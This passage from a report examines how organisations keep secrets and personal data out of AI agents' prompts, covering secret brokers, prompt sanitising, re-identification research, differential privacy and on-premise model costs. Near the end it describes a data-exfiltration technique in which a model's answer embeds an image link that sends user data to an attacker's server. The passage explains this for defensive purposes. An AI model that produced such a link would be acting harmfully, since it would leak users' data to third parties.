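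The team should start by copying the local transcripts, because they will disappear soonest. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default, and a developer embarrassed about a mistake may delete them earlier. The team should then search the copies for known secrets and customer identifiers, and compare the times with the gateway's records. AGGIB's open-source tool *Stroq* searches stored Claude Code, Codex and Cursor sessions for known secrets. The team also needs to protect its copies, which contain everything the agent read.

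### Audit logs, client records and canaries as evidence

Each kind of record covers a different part of the journey from the file to the provider.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and telemetry from the client | Which files the agent read and what its tools returned | Incomplete if the user deletes them or the client adds text without recording it |
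| Gateway log with full text | Exactly what the client sent through the gateway | Contains nothing about requests that took another route |
| Provider's audit log | Which account made a request and when; on some plans, the text | The provider decides what it records and for how long |
| Canary token | That somebody read and used a planted value | Gives no list of what else that person read |

A client's transcript is usually the best evidence of what a coding agent read, because it links the text to a file. It is slightly weaker evidence of what the provider received, because a laptop that lost its connection just after the agent read a file may never have sent the contents. For most purposes, the team should assume the contents were sent. Telemetry that the client sends to a company server is harder for a user to delete than the transcript, but it helps only if the company configured it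 to include file names or content.

A provider's log can confirm that a request arrived more directly than anything on the customer's side can, but the customer has to rely on the provider for the log's accuracy. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot drew criticism in September 2025 for a glitch that allowed false audit logs. The customer's privacy settings can also remove evidence, since under zero data retention the provider should have no prompt to show an investigator. A company that chooses this setting therefore has more reason to keep its own records.

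Customers can use canary tokens to detect theft themselves. A company with 20 repositories might put a different fake cloud key in each, next to the real settings. If someone tries to use one, the company knows which repository it came from and which real keys to replace first. Changing the canaries every week also helps to date the theft, because a key created in the second week of March can't have been copied in February. An alert doesn't prove that the provider was at fault, since a thief could have taken the key from a laptop or the repository itself. Planting separate canaries in prompts to each provider, as Dragos did, helps narrow down the source.

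The company can also add the fake keys to its gateway's blocking rules. A match shows that an agent has read a settings file, even if nobody ever uses the key. Matches are almost never false alarms, because the key has no legitimate purpose. The agent may also set off the alarm that detects use of a fake key, by trying the key while it debugs a program. Those attempts should come from the company's own network addresses, so an analyst can usually recognise them.

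The absence of a canary alert is little evidence that no sensitive data was sent to the provider. Identifying the 30 customer rows requires a transcript or a full-text log, because no canary can detect them.

### Which gaps product changes have closed

Vendors can reply that most of these gaps come from incomplete deployment, and that products are closing them. Several changes in 2026 support this. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that, from mid-April, label-based rules for Copilot would apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored. Microsoft also made its checks on Copilot prompts generally available and included them for all Copilot users. *AI Hooks for Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* (McDaniel, 2026) describes GitGuardian hooks that check for secrets inside all three coding agents.

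Progress on finding and inspecting agents that run on laptops has been slower. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft's endpoint security product was gaining the ability to discover such tools and to protect what Miller calls a narrow but important range of them. In July, *Data Security & AI Report* (Mhungu, 2026) still listed discovering and blocking local agents as a preview feature, and reported that most security teams couldn't see these agents at all. Microsoft announced DLP for local agents in November, but Hoitingh reports that most features announced at the same event won't enter public preview until January 2027. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (Windows Forum, 2026) gives the same estimated date for a control that would keep sensitive but unlabelled files out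 of answers from Cowork, Microsoft's office agent.

The vendors are therefore right that the gap is narrowing, but much of it remains in December 2026 for a company that relies only on Microsoft's tools. New features also create new gaps. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told McMahon that errors like the Copilot fault are unavoidable while companies release new AI features so often, and that customers often lack the tools to manage each feature.

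Better coverage would help much more with some of the gaps than with others.

| Gap | What can close it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal agents | A hook, gateway or network proxy for every agent | Agents that nobody has registered |
| Clients that reject the proxy | The company's certificate on the client's list | Devices the company doesn't manage |
| Cloud-hosted agents | A self-hosted environment | Sessions on the provider's own machines |
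| Personal accounts | Account restrictions at the proxy and forced login | Employees' own devices and networks |
| Logs without content | Transcripts or full-text gateway records | The need to secure those records |
| Reworded text | Language-model classifiers, in part | Meanings that depend on facts outside the text |
| Combined records | Classifiers with access to company data, in part | Inferences that nobody anticipated |

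Sensitive information is hard to detect once it has been reworded or combined, because the tool has to judge what a passage means to someone who knows the company. "Project Bunny is on schedule for March" is harmless if Bunny is an office move but market-sensitive if it is a takeover. Even a better language model couldn't tell which from the sentence alone, and neither could a human reader. The company could give the tool a list of secret projects, but it would then have to protect the list and keep it up to date.

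The tool also can't determine from the content of data whether an agent is permitted to use it. The same salary sheet may be an authorised input for a payroll agent but a leak when a coding agent finds it. A company can write a separate rule for each agent, but this works well only when an agent has one narrow job. A general assistant might prepare a budget and then fix a website, so the data it is permitted to use changes with each task, and usually nobody has written down what that data is.

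## Keeping sensitive values out of the context

A data loss prevention tool has to recognise a password before it can block it. An organisation can avoid this difficulty by keeping the password out of the model's context window. This is often practical because another program can log in for the agent.

Personal data is harder to withhold because the task often depends on it. An agent can't answer a customer's complaint without reading it.

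### How a secret broker works

A secret broker is a program that fetches secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes one for Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault for passwords and keys. Suppose an agent has to look up some users in a company database. With a full broker, this takes four steps:

1. The model writes a command with a reference where the password would go: `{{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/db-creds:SecretString:password}}`. This names the secret and the field, but not the value.
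2. The command runs through `asm-exec`, a wrapper program on the user's machine, which gets the real password from Secrets Manager and puts it in place of the reference.
3. The wrapper starts the database program, which logs in and runs the query.
4. A filter removes any copy of the password from the output before the agent adds the output to the context.

AWS's instructions cover only the first three steps, so an organisation has to add the filter itself. The filter is simple to build because the broker has the exact password to search for, but exact matching would miss a re-encoded copy.

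AWS also supplies a hook that blocks the agent from fetching a password directly from Secrets Manager and instructs it to use a reference instead. The hook loads when a session starts, so a developer who installs it mid-session has to restart the agent.

AWS calls all this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". The wrapper will pass the password to any command, including `echo`, which would print it where the agent can read it. AWS's list of blocked calls does not cover this case. The wrapper also passes the password as a command argument, and many systems let a user list the arguments of running programs. The agent runs under an identity that is allowed to read the secret, so any call the hook fails to recognise would succeed. AWS therefore advises customers to give that identity access only to the secrets it needs, monitor its use of them and restrict the network connections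 through which it can request them.

### Browser logins and sandboxes

A password manager can sign an agent in to a website without putting the password in the agent's context. In 1Password's integration with Claude's desktop app, Claude names the site it needs to sign in to, and the user approves the request in 1Password's own app. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password's browser extension fills in the password, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it did not, the extension clears the fields before Claude reads the page again.

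Claude receives the title of the saved item, the username or email address, and the site's address. After the login, it can also read whatever the account displays, such as a bank balance, even if the password was withheld.

AWS's wrapper gives the real password to the program it starts, and that program may write it to a log that the agent later reads. A proxy can prevent this by adding the secret only after the request has left the program. Docker does this in its sandboxes, which run an agent inside a small virtual machine. The user's keys stay in the host computer's keychain, and the variable that would normally hold a key is set to `proxy-managed`. When a program in the sandbox contacts a service that the user has approved for that key, a proxy on the host inserts the real one. A program that logs its settings therefore records only the placeholder.

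The agent also can't read secret files in the user's home directory, such as SSH keys and cloud credentials, because the sandbox exposes only the project folder. But it can still read a `.env` file in that folder. Docker says that even a fully compromised sandbox contains no real secret, which is true only if the developer has removed the secrets from the project. The proxy works for keys that programs send in web requests, but most databases use other protocols, so their passwords usually need a different broker.

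| Broker | What the model receives | What has the real secret | How the secret could still enter the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's wrapper | A reference | The wrapper and the program it starts | The program prints or logs it |
| 1Password's extension | The item's title, username and site | 1Password's software and, briefly, the web page | The website displays it after the login |
| Docker's proxy | A placeholder | The host's keychain, the proxy and the service that receives the request | The service repeats it in a response, or a copy remains in the project folder |

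### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Some secrets will enter a context despite these measures, so it helps if they expire quickly and grant little access. For example, a company can issue an agent a token that can read only one database table and expires after 15 minutes. The provider may store the token for 30 days, but a thief who finds it the next morning can't use it.

The expiry time has to be short to make much difference. A token that lasted a full working day might still have been useful to the thieves in the Dragos study, who tested some keys within hours.

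1Password's extension discards its copy of an approved password when the task ends, or after nine hours at most, but the password itself works until someone changes it.

A narrow token also limits the damage an agent can do by mistake, since a token that can only read a table can't delete it. But someone has to work out which permissions each task needs, and the agent will fail if they leave one out.

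### One support message, sanitised four ways

A broker keeps a password out of the context, but not the data that the password gives access to. In one of AWS's examples, the agent asks for ten rows of a table called `users`. It then sends all ten rows to the model provider in its next request. The agent could ask for fewer columns, but it may still need some personal data to do its job.

Sanitising a prompt means removing or changing sensitive details before sending it. Deletion removes the details, and masking replaces them with a general label, such as NAME. Consistent placeholders give each value its own label, such as PERSON_1, and a local program keeps a list of labels and values so that it can restore the real values afterwards. Synthetic substitutes are realistic but false values, which a local program can also swap back for the real ones.

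Suppose a customer sends this message:

> This is Maria Lindqvist. You charged my husband Erik's card, 4471, twice for one £48 order, then sent the refund to my card, 9032. I'm off work after surgery and our rent is due on Friday. Please move the refund to Erik's card.

The agent has to write a reply and tell a payment tool to move the refund.

| Method | Part of what the provider receives | What the model can no longer do |
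|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "You charged my husband's card twice for one £48 order, then sent the refund to my card." | Address the customer by name, or give the payment tool a card number |
| Masking | "This is NAME. You charged my husband NAME's card, CARD, twice for one £48 order, then sent the refund to my card, CARD." | Tell the payment tool which card is which, because both have the same label |
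| Consistent placeholders | "This is PERSON_1. You charged my husband PERSON_2's card, CARD_1, twice for one £48 order, then sent the refund to my card, CARD_2." | Anything that depends on the value itself, such as noticing a mistyped card number |
| Synthetic substitutes | "This is Anna Berg. You charged my husband Jonas's card, 2210, twice for one £48 order, then sent the refund to my card, 6685." | The same, and it may draw false conclusions from the invented values |

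Consistent placeholders work best here. The model can call the payment tool to move £48 from CARD_2 to CARD_1, and the local program inserts the real card numbers before the tool runs.

All four versions still include the surgery and the rent, because a tool that looks for names and numbers does not flag them. If the company removes them too, the model's reply can't express sympathy or account for Friday's importance.

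### Restoring the real values

The original values can be restored only if the model copies each placeholder exactly. Hall, in *Your Coding Agent Doesn't Need Your Secrets*, describes a local proxy that adds an instruction to treat placeholders as opaque and reproduce them unchanged. Without that instruction, according to Hall, the model may reply that it doesn't know what a placeholder refers to. Placeholders can also arrive in two pieces when a provider streams its response, so the proxy has to reassemble them.

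The local program needs a rule for cases where the model changes PERSON_1 to "Person 1" or invents a PERSON_3. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) restores only placeholders that match an entry in the local list and leaves the rest unchanged. A customer might then get a letter addressed to "Person 1", but that is better than a letter with another customer's name on it. Such failures are harder to notice with synthetic substitutes. If the model shortens the substitute "Anna Berg" to "A. Berg", a simple search for the full name will miss it, and the fake name will stay in a letter that looks normal.

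An agent resends its history, so a local program that sanitised only the newest message would send the real values one turn later. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) avoids this by keeping two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with substitutes for the provider.

The same problem arises if the program restores values too early. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) compared two versions of a placeholder system on 200 office tasks. When the system restored values while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the text it released to the agent, compared with 1.6% when it waited until an authorised tool needed them. Waiting did not make the agent noticeably less helpful.

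### What sanitising costs the task

Ma and colleagues also measured how well several methods protected identifiers and how much each method reduced the agent's helpfulness, which a judging model scored from 0 to 3. The agent was an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Exact identifiers that reached the agent's final action | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 13.7% | 2.42 |
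| Placeholders, with a trained detector | 3.1% | 2.21 |
| Dummy values | 2.1% | 1.69 |

Replacing identifiers with dummy values protected them about as well as using placeholders, but it harmed the agent's work much more because the agent acted on the invented details.

Jathanna reports the opposite ranking, with synthetic substitutes scoring 94.85% for similarity in meaning and placeholders scoring 81.59%. But this test favours substitutes, because a false name resembles a real name more than a label does. It also does not measure whether an agent moves the refund to the right card, so the results from Ma and colleagues are more informative for agents that take actions.

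How much sensitive data reaches the provider depends mainly on the detector. On 300 documents full of personal details, Ma and colleagues found that Presidio left 52.2% of identifiers in the text, while their trained detector left 7.4% but also removed about a fifth of the harmless text. The gap was smaller on a set of agent tasks where most identifiers were ordinary names and email addresses. There, Presidio left 8.9% and the trained detector left 1.8%.

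The best method also depends on the task. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) altered the five sensitive statements in each of 384 prompts and used another model to score the responses. When the user wanted a specific task done, replacing health details with false ones harmed the responses far more than deleting them, because the model reasoned from the wrong illness. When the user wanted a personal conversation, false details worked slightly better than none, since the model could still respond with sympathy.

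Liu and colleagues then trained a small local model, Veilmind-4B, to decide whether to keep, remove or replace each detail. In a test on 200 prompts, its privacy mode still sent 40.5% of the sensitive statements to the hosted model. In its utility mode, which keeps more details, a judging model rated 86.8% of the responses at least as good as those to the original prompts. A company would have to choose between these results, and even the privacy mode would be a weak safeguard for medical notes.

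### Splitting the work between a local and a hosted model

In local-first routing, a small model on the organisation's own machine handles the sensitive material and a larger hosted model receives only what it needs. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (Langiu, 2026) proposes a local "Privacy Guard" that shortens each prompt, removes secrets and chooses a destination based on the remaining risk. The destinations range from free public services to the organisation's own hardware.

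Langiu tested how well a local model with 7 billion parameters removed 3,250 secrets from 1,000 generated prompts. The model missed 420 of them, or 12.9%, although the paper's abstract uses the phrase "Zero Leakage". It removed all the personal secrets, such as medical data and national insurance numbers. Every leak came from long, untidy prompts containing institutional secrets, where the model missed 33.6% of the keys and network addresses. Many of these were in server logs, which coding agents routinely read.

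The results also varied with the model and the way it ran. In an earlier test of 40 prompts, a version of the same model running on different software leaked at least one secret from every prompt. On 50 of the hardest prompts, a 30-billion-parameter model leaked 54.4% of the secrets, while a 70-billion-parameter model leaked 1.2%. Langiu concludes that an organisation should run a pattern scanner before the local model.

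Shortening the prompts did not seem to harm the responses. A judging model compared 40 pairs of responses and preferred the response to the shortened prompt in 34 and the response to the original in four. This small test measured preference, so it doesn't show that the shortened prompts kept every fact a real task would need.

In another experiment, Langiu's local model read server logs of about 11,300 tokens, found the main fault and translated the sentence describing it. The hosted model only had to write an email about the fault, so it didn't need the log. The hosted model's bill for 118 logs fell from a projected $6.71 to $0.16. The experiment didn't measure whether the local model had found the right fault, and the hosted model can't correct a wrong choice because it doesn't see the log.

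*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planning in the hosted model instead. Suppose Alice has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. The hosted model receives only the labels BALANCE and RENT, and outputs a tool call that subtracts RENT from BALANCE. A program on Alice's device inserts the numbers, runs the tool and gets $234. The local model then summarizes the result, replaces any sensitive values with labels and sends the summary to the hosted model. The raw tool output stays on the device.

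Having a local model identify sensitive values and ordinary code replace them suits agents well, because tool results contain most of the sensitive data. The model doesn't rewrite the text itself, so it can't corrupt a card number by miscopying it. But the code can't hide a value that the model misses.

Yuan and colleagues report that PAAC was 15–36% more accurate than earlier systems that split work between a device and the cloud, and leaked one-sixth to one-half as much. These headline figures do not include a comparison with a hosted agent that receives everything, so a company can't use them to work out how much accuracy it would give up. The leakage measure counts only exact copies of the values. The hosted model still receives the information that Alice has a bank balance and pays rent, which Yuan and colleagues treat as necessary for planning.

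### Identifying people from the details that remain

Removing someone's name doesn't stop a reader from working out who they are. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues in ordinary text. Agents with web search can then look for a person who fits the clues. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) found that an agent with internet access could identify, with high precision, pseudonymous Hacker News users and participants in anonymised interviews.

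In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether masking prevents models from identifying people. They generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people, so they knew the correct answers. They masked 143 of the interviews with Presidio, which changed only 0.42% of the characters, and asked 12 combinations of models and settings to name the speakers. At least one combination named the speaker correctly in 85.3% of the masked interviews. Masking lowered average accuracy only from 75.1% to 62.0%, because a job, a project and a period of time can identify someone without a name.

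*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk against US census data. It counted a person as identified if the attacking model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people. Across the tools tested, the attacker identified 44% of people when the text gave their details in standard form and 69% when it gave them in unusual forms. When the text only implied the details, the tools reduced the rate only slightly, from 32% to 28%.

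These figures are higher than an organisation should expect for ordinary customers, because both teams chose people who were easy to identify. Wen and Li used Reddit users who had linked to public pages about themselves, and selected interviews that at least one model had already solved. Krčo and colleagues chose people whose combination of details was nearly unique. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they found matches for 43, or 3.4%, but had no list of participants' names to confirm them.

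Masking is still useful. A thief who searches stolen prompts for card numbers won't find any in a properly masked message, and readers also learn less from masked text. Ma and colleagues asked people whether they could infer a particular sensitive fact from text used in agent tasks. Readers could do so in every unprotected sample, in 53% of those masked by Presidio and in 35% of those masked with the trained detector. Each method had only 17 samples, so the percentages are rough. A judging model's answers to the same question matched the human readers' answers little more often than chance, so leakage figures that come only from a model call for caution.

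Maria's masked message would give a stranger few clues to her identity. The risk of identification grows if the agent also reads her 20 earlier messages, which mention her town, her employer and her child's school. Masking would protect the engineer in Lisbon even less, because three records together revealed the illness and none of them linked it to a name.

The law distinguishes between removing names and making someone unidentifiable. Krčo and colleagues explain that data without direct identifiers is usually only "pseudonymous" under the GDPR, so the regulation still applies. A company that masks its support messages therefore still needs a proper contract with the model provider. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that sanitising gives "surface-level protection" because it ignores the context that makes information sensitive.

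An organisation can change the identifying details as well as the names. When Wen and Li replaced these details with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy fell to 34.2%, and for 44 of the 143 interviews, no model could identify the speaker. But the replacements also made the interviews partly false. That might be acceptable in a study of how people talk about their work, but not in a referral letter, where the patient's age and occupation need to be correct.

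### Why differential privacy is hard to apply to a prompt

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn, where masking offers only test results. It adds randomness so that similar inputs are likely to produce the same output. A random procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs *x* and *x*′ and any set of outputs *S*:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

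A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a database, neighbouring inputs usually differ in one person's record. An analyst can add a little noise to the average age of 90,000 customers and still get a useful answer, because no single customer affects the average much.

A prompt contains one person's message rather than an average over many people. If the guarantee covers the whole message, its neighbours are all the other messages Maria might have sent, and the provider has to receive much the same text whichever one she wrote. But a useful answer depends on what distinguishes her message from the others.

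Suppose the only private fact is which of two cards should get the refund. A local program can report the right card with probability e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) and the wrong one otherwise. With ε = 1, the refund goes to the wrong card 27% of the time. With ε = 5, this falls to 0.7%, but an observer who thought the two cards equally likely can guess the right one with 99.3% confidence. The agent refunds the right card exactly as often as this observer guesses it, so no value of ε gives both privacy and a reliable refund. A placeholder avoids the conflict because the model doesn't need to know the card number, but it gives no privacy guarantee for the rest of the message.

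Whole sentences are worse because each word has many possible replacements. If the program picks from 10,000 words and every wrong word is equally likely, ε = 5 keeps the original word only about 1.5% of the time. The values of ε also add up over the words in a message, so the overall guarantee weakens as the message gets longer.

Some methods relax the guarantee and favour replacements with similar meanings. Krčo and colleagues tested one of these, TEM, with ε = 11, and the attacker still identified 88% of the people whose details the text stated explicitly. Such replacements also don't work for passwords, code or account numbers, where changing one character can break the task. Yuan and colleagues show the same problem with numbers. If noise changes Alice's balance to $1,500 and her rent to $980, the hosted model may subtract them itself and report $520 instead of the correct $234.

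A program could limit the noise to the sensitive parts of a prompt, but Ma and colleagues point out that the guarantee would not cover the untouched text or the agent's later outputs. If the program randomised Maria's card afresh each time it was resent, with ε = 1, the provider could take the card that appeared most often across 37 requests and be right more than 99% of the time. The program would therefore have to choose a card once and send it every time, even if it was the wrong one.

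## Running the model on the organisation's own hardware

Brokers and placeholders limit what an outside provider receives. An organisation can also avoid using an outside provider by running the model on a server it controls, which engineers call on-premise inference. The agent could then send the model Maria's full message, including the surgery, the rent and the real card numbers.

### Four arrangements that sound alike

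| Arrangement | What it means | Who can read a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| On-premise inference | The organisation runs the model on machines in its own building or data centre | The organisation's administrators |
| Isolated network | The same, on a network with no connection to the internet | Administrators with access to that network |
| Private cloud tenancy | The organisation rents machines that it does not share with other customers | The organisation's administrators, and any cloud staff who can reach the underlying machine |
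| Regional data residency | A provider undertakes to keep prompts in a chosen country or region | The provider |

A residency option changes where the provider stores its copy of the data, but the provider can still read it. A private tenancy stops other customers, and perhaps the model's developer, from sharing the environment. The cloud company still controls the hardware, so its staff may be able to read the machine's memory unless special hardware prevents it.

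Isolated networks are common in defence and in some banks and clinics, according to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI applications. Once copied onto such a network, the model can run without an outside connection.

A court can still order the disclosure of stored prompts when an organisation runs the model on its own hardware. The organisation holds any copies, so a litigant would demand them from it instead of from a provider.

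### Models, software and staff

The organisation needs a model whose developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their best models. Licences for published weights vary. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, releases Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, while many smaller models use standard licences such as Apache 2.0.

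Serving software, such as the widely used free programs vLLM and SGLang, loads the weights and answers requests through an API, so an agent can use the local server much as it would use a hosted one. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gave a single command that starts the model on eight GPUs. But it warned that only vLLM's ready-made Docker images worked, because the release depended on unfinished versions of other software. Someone on the staff has to deal with this kind of problem at every upgrade.

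Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of developers about open models, which it defines as those with downloadable weights. Of 1,411 respondents, 27% named infrastructure cost as a challenge, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% deployment complexity. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. The questions covered open models in general, so some respondents may have been using models hosted by another company.

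### How much memory a model needs

Running the model takes roughly *P* × *b* + *T* × *c* bytes of memory, where *P* is the number of parameters (the individual weights), *b* is the bytes per parameter, *T* is the total number of tokens in all open sessions and *c* is the bytes the server stores for each token.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, but the set changes from token to token, so the server normally keeps them all in memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights should take 1.4 TB. The actual files take 1.56 TB, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), partly because some components use more than 4 bits, as SGLang's *Kimi K3* explains for the earlier version of the model.

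For the second term, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives 33 KiB per token (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). A session of 200,000 tokens takes about 6.8 GB, and one that fills the million-token window takes about 35 GB. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the layers that process earlier text use at most 2,048 earlier positions at a time. This saves computation more than memory, because the other positions have to stay available for the next step.

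A server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs has a little over 2 TB of GPU memory. The weights take up 195 GB of each GPU, which leaves perhaps 60 to 80 GB. Each GPU usually keeps its own copy of the session data, so the server has room for about ten sessions of 200,000 tokens, or two of a million. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, has run K3.1 Pro on one such server. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for K3, which would serve far more people.

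The memory needed per token of context varies so much between models that a long session can take more memory than the weights. Raschka's catalogue includes a 33-billion-parameter model for coding agents that needs 208 KiB per token. At 4 bits, its weights would take 16.5 GB, but a single 200,000-token session would take about 43 GB.

### What a DGX Spark can run

The cheapest machine Dragos lists for running models locally is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, at $6,950. It has 128 GB of memory, and NVIDIA (2026) says it can run models of up to 200 billion parameters at 4-bit precision. This is consistent with the estimate, since a model that size would take 100 GB and leave some memory for sessions.

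Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for this machine. Its weights alone would fill more than twelve such machines, and NVIDIA's datasheet describes linking only two.

NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super does fit, according to the company's *What Is the Best Way to Deploy a Secure Always-On AI Assistant* (2026). A version from October needs 60 GB for its weights at 4 bits and 8 KiB for each token of context, so a million-token session would bring the total to about 69 GB. The model would not fit in the 64 GB Spark, which starts at $4,999 (Kampman, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, 2026). A buyer of that machine would need a model closer in size to the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

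### A year's cost at two volumes

If an agent makes 40 requests in a typical task, averaging 50,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each, it uses 2 million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens in total. APXML's *Kimi K3* lists API prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the task would cost $6.30.

That figure is too high if the provider discounts cached text, because most of each request repeats the previous one. If 90% of the input costs a tenth of the normal price, the task costs $1.44.

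The organisation's own server would cost about $371,000 a year, assuming a price of $600,000 spread over four years, 20 kW of power and cooling at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, and one engineer at $200,000 a year. These figures are round assumptions, not quoted prices.

| Volume, over 250 working days | API without cache discount | API with cache discount | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks a day | $15,750 | $3,600 | $371,000 |
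| 400 tasks a day | $630,000 | $144,000 | $371,000 |

At the low volume, the server costs between 24 and 103 times as much as the API. At the high volume, the server is cheaper only without the discount. It breaks even at about 236 tasks a day without the discount and about 1,030 with it. The comparison assumes that one server can keep up, which at 400 tasks a day means producing about 280 tokens a second throughout an eight-hour day. An organisation that couldn't tolerate an outage would need a second server.

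Prices for hosted models can also rise. Mozilla reports that in August DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. A company that has bought its own server avoids such increases, but it can't return the server if its agents do less work than it expected.

A Spark is much cheaper. Averaged over three years of running constantly at 240 watts, it would cost about $2,570 a year before staff time. That is $1,030 less than the low-volume API bill with the discount, but two days of the engineer's time would cost more than this saving. The Spark would also run a far smaller model, and smaller models usually cost less through an API too.

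Dell's *Your Employee's Consumer AI Tools are a Data Liability* gives a more favourable example. The technology publication ServeTheHome used a Dell machine with the same chip to automate its business reporting. Setup took about five hours, and the machine was on course to pay for itself within a year. Dell sells the machine, but the example is plausible for a steady, repetitive job that a small model does well.

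### How far open-weight models are behind

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on an index that scores old and new models on one scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A hosted model had first reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind hosted models. Companies that can't use Chinese models such as K3.1 Pro would be about three months further behind.

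This index is general, and the gap on agent tasks seems to be somewhat larger. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind, using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete. It calculated that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Barry found a still larger gap in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

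The gap also depends on the kind of work. In the results Mozilla collected, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line tasks, nearly matching OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. On real software-engineering tickets, Kimi K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. In professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

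Most of these scores come from the companies that make the models. Marie (2026) warns in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers often publish agent scores with very little information about the tools, prompts and settings behind them, so a half-point difference means nothing. The tests also predate K3.1 Pro and the newest hosted models. A reasonable estimate of the present gap is three to seven months.

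A model from last summer is good enough for much office and programming work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. An agent that answers Maria or fixes a login bug probably doesn't need the best model available.

The gap matters more for long unsupervised tasks, security testing and work that depends on details scattered through a very long context. In one test with a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the planted facts and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones may differ less.

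The gap is wider on cheaper hardware. On another general index, Mozilla put the best model that runs on one server ten points below the leading model, and the best that runs on a single GPU 23 points below. A company that buys a Spark will therefore be using a model much more than three months behind the leading one.

Some organisations would lose less than these comparisons suggest. A bank that can't accept Anthropic's 30-day retention rule may be unable to use the Fable models, so it should compare a local model with the hosted models it is allowed to use. A company can also use a local model for sensitive material and a hosted one for the rest.

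### What still leaves the building

Running the model locally keeps its input inside the organisation, but the agent's tools can still send data out. Suppose a local agent handling Maria's refund searches the web for "Maria Lindqvist duplicate card charge". The search company receives her name and her problem. If the agent then updates a customer record in a hosted sales system, the company hosting that system receives the update.

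The agent program may make its own network connections. Claude Code's hostname check, for example, contacts Anthropic whichever company runs the model. Another program might include part of a prompt in a crash report. If a program lists local and hosted models in the same menu, an employee can send a salary sheet to a provider by selecting the wrong model. An administrator has to check each program for such features and disable them.

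An attacker can use the same routes. PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* gives an example in which the model's answer contains a link to an image on an attacker's server, with the user's data in the address. When the application displays the answer, it requests the image and so sends the data to the attacker, wherever the model runs.

NVIDIA's *Which Agent Runtime Prevents Code and Prompts From Leaving the Operator's Infrastructure?* (2026) treats local inference and limits on outgoing traffic as two separate layers, but local inference makes the second easier to build because the firewall no longer has to allow traffic to a model provider. A local model server can answer prompts without any outside connections, so the organisation can block them all. The machine running the agent is harder to restrict if its tasks require the web, but it needs access only to the addresses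 those tasks use.

In its guide to running a coding agent with a local model, NVIDIA tells users to try the setup only on a fresh machine with no personal data, confidential information or sensitive credentials, in case these limits fail.

### Logs and security work inside the organisation

Dell says an advantage of local systems is that employees' document uploads appear in the company's audit logs. This helps investigators, but if the logs contain full prompts, they also put salary sheets, legal memos and diagnoses from across the organisation in one place.

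For some data, a log on the organisation's own hardware is worse than a provider's log. An employee at a distant provider has little interest in what a particular accountant earns, but the accountant's colleagues may be very interested. If 40 people in the IT department can search the logs, the organisation has disclosed any salaries in them to 40 more insiders. It can reduce the harm by logging file names instead of text, deleting full prompts after a few days and recording who searches the logs.

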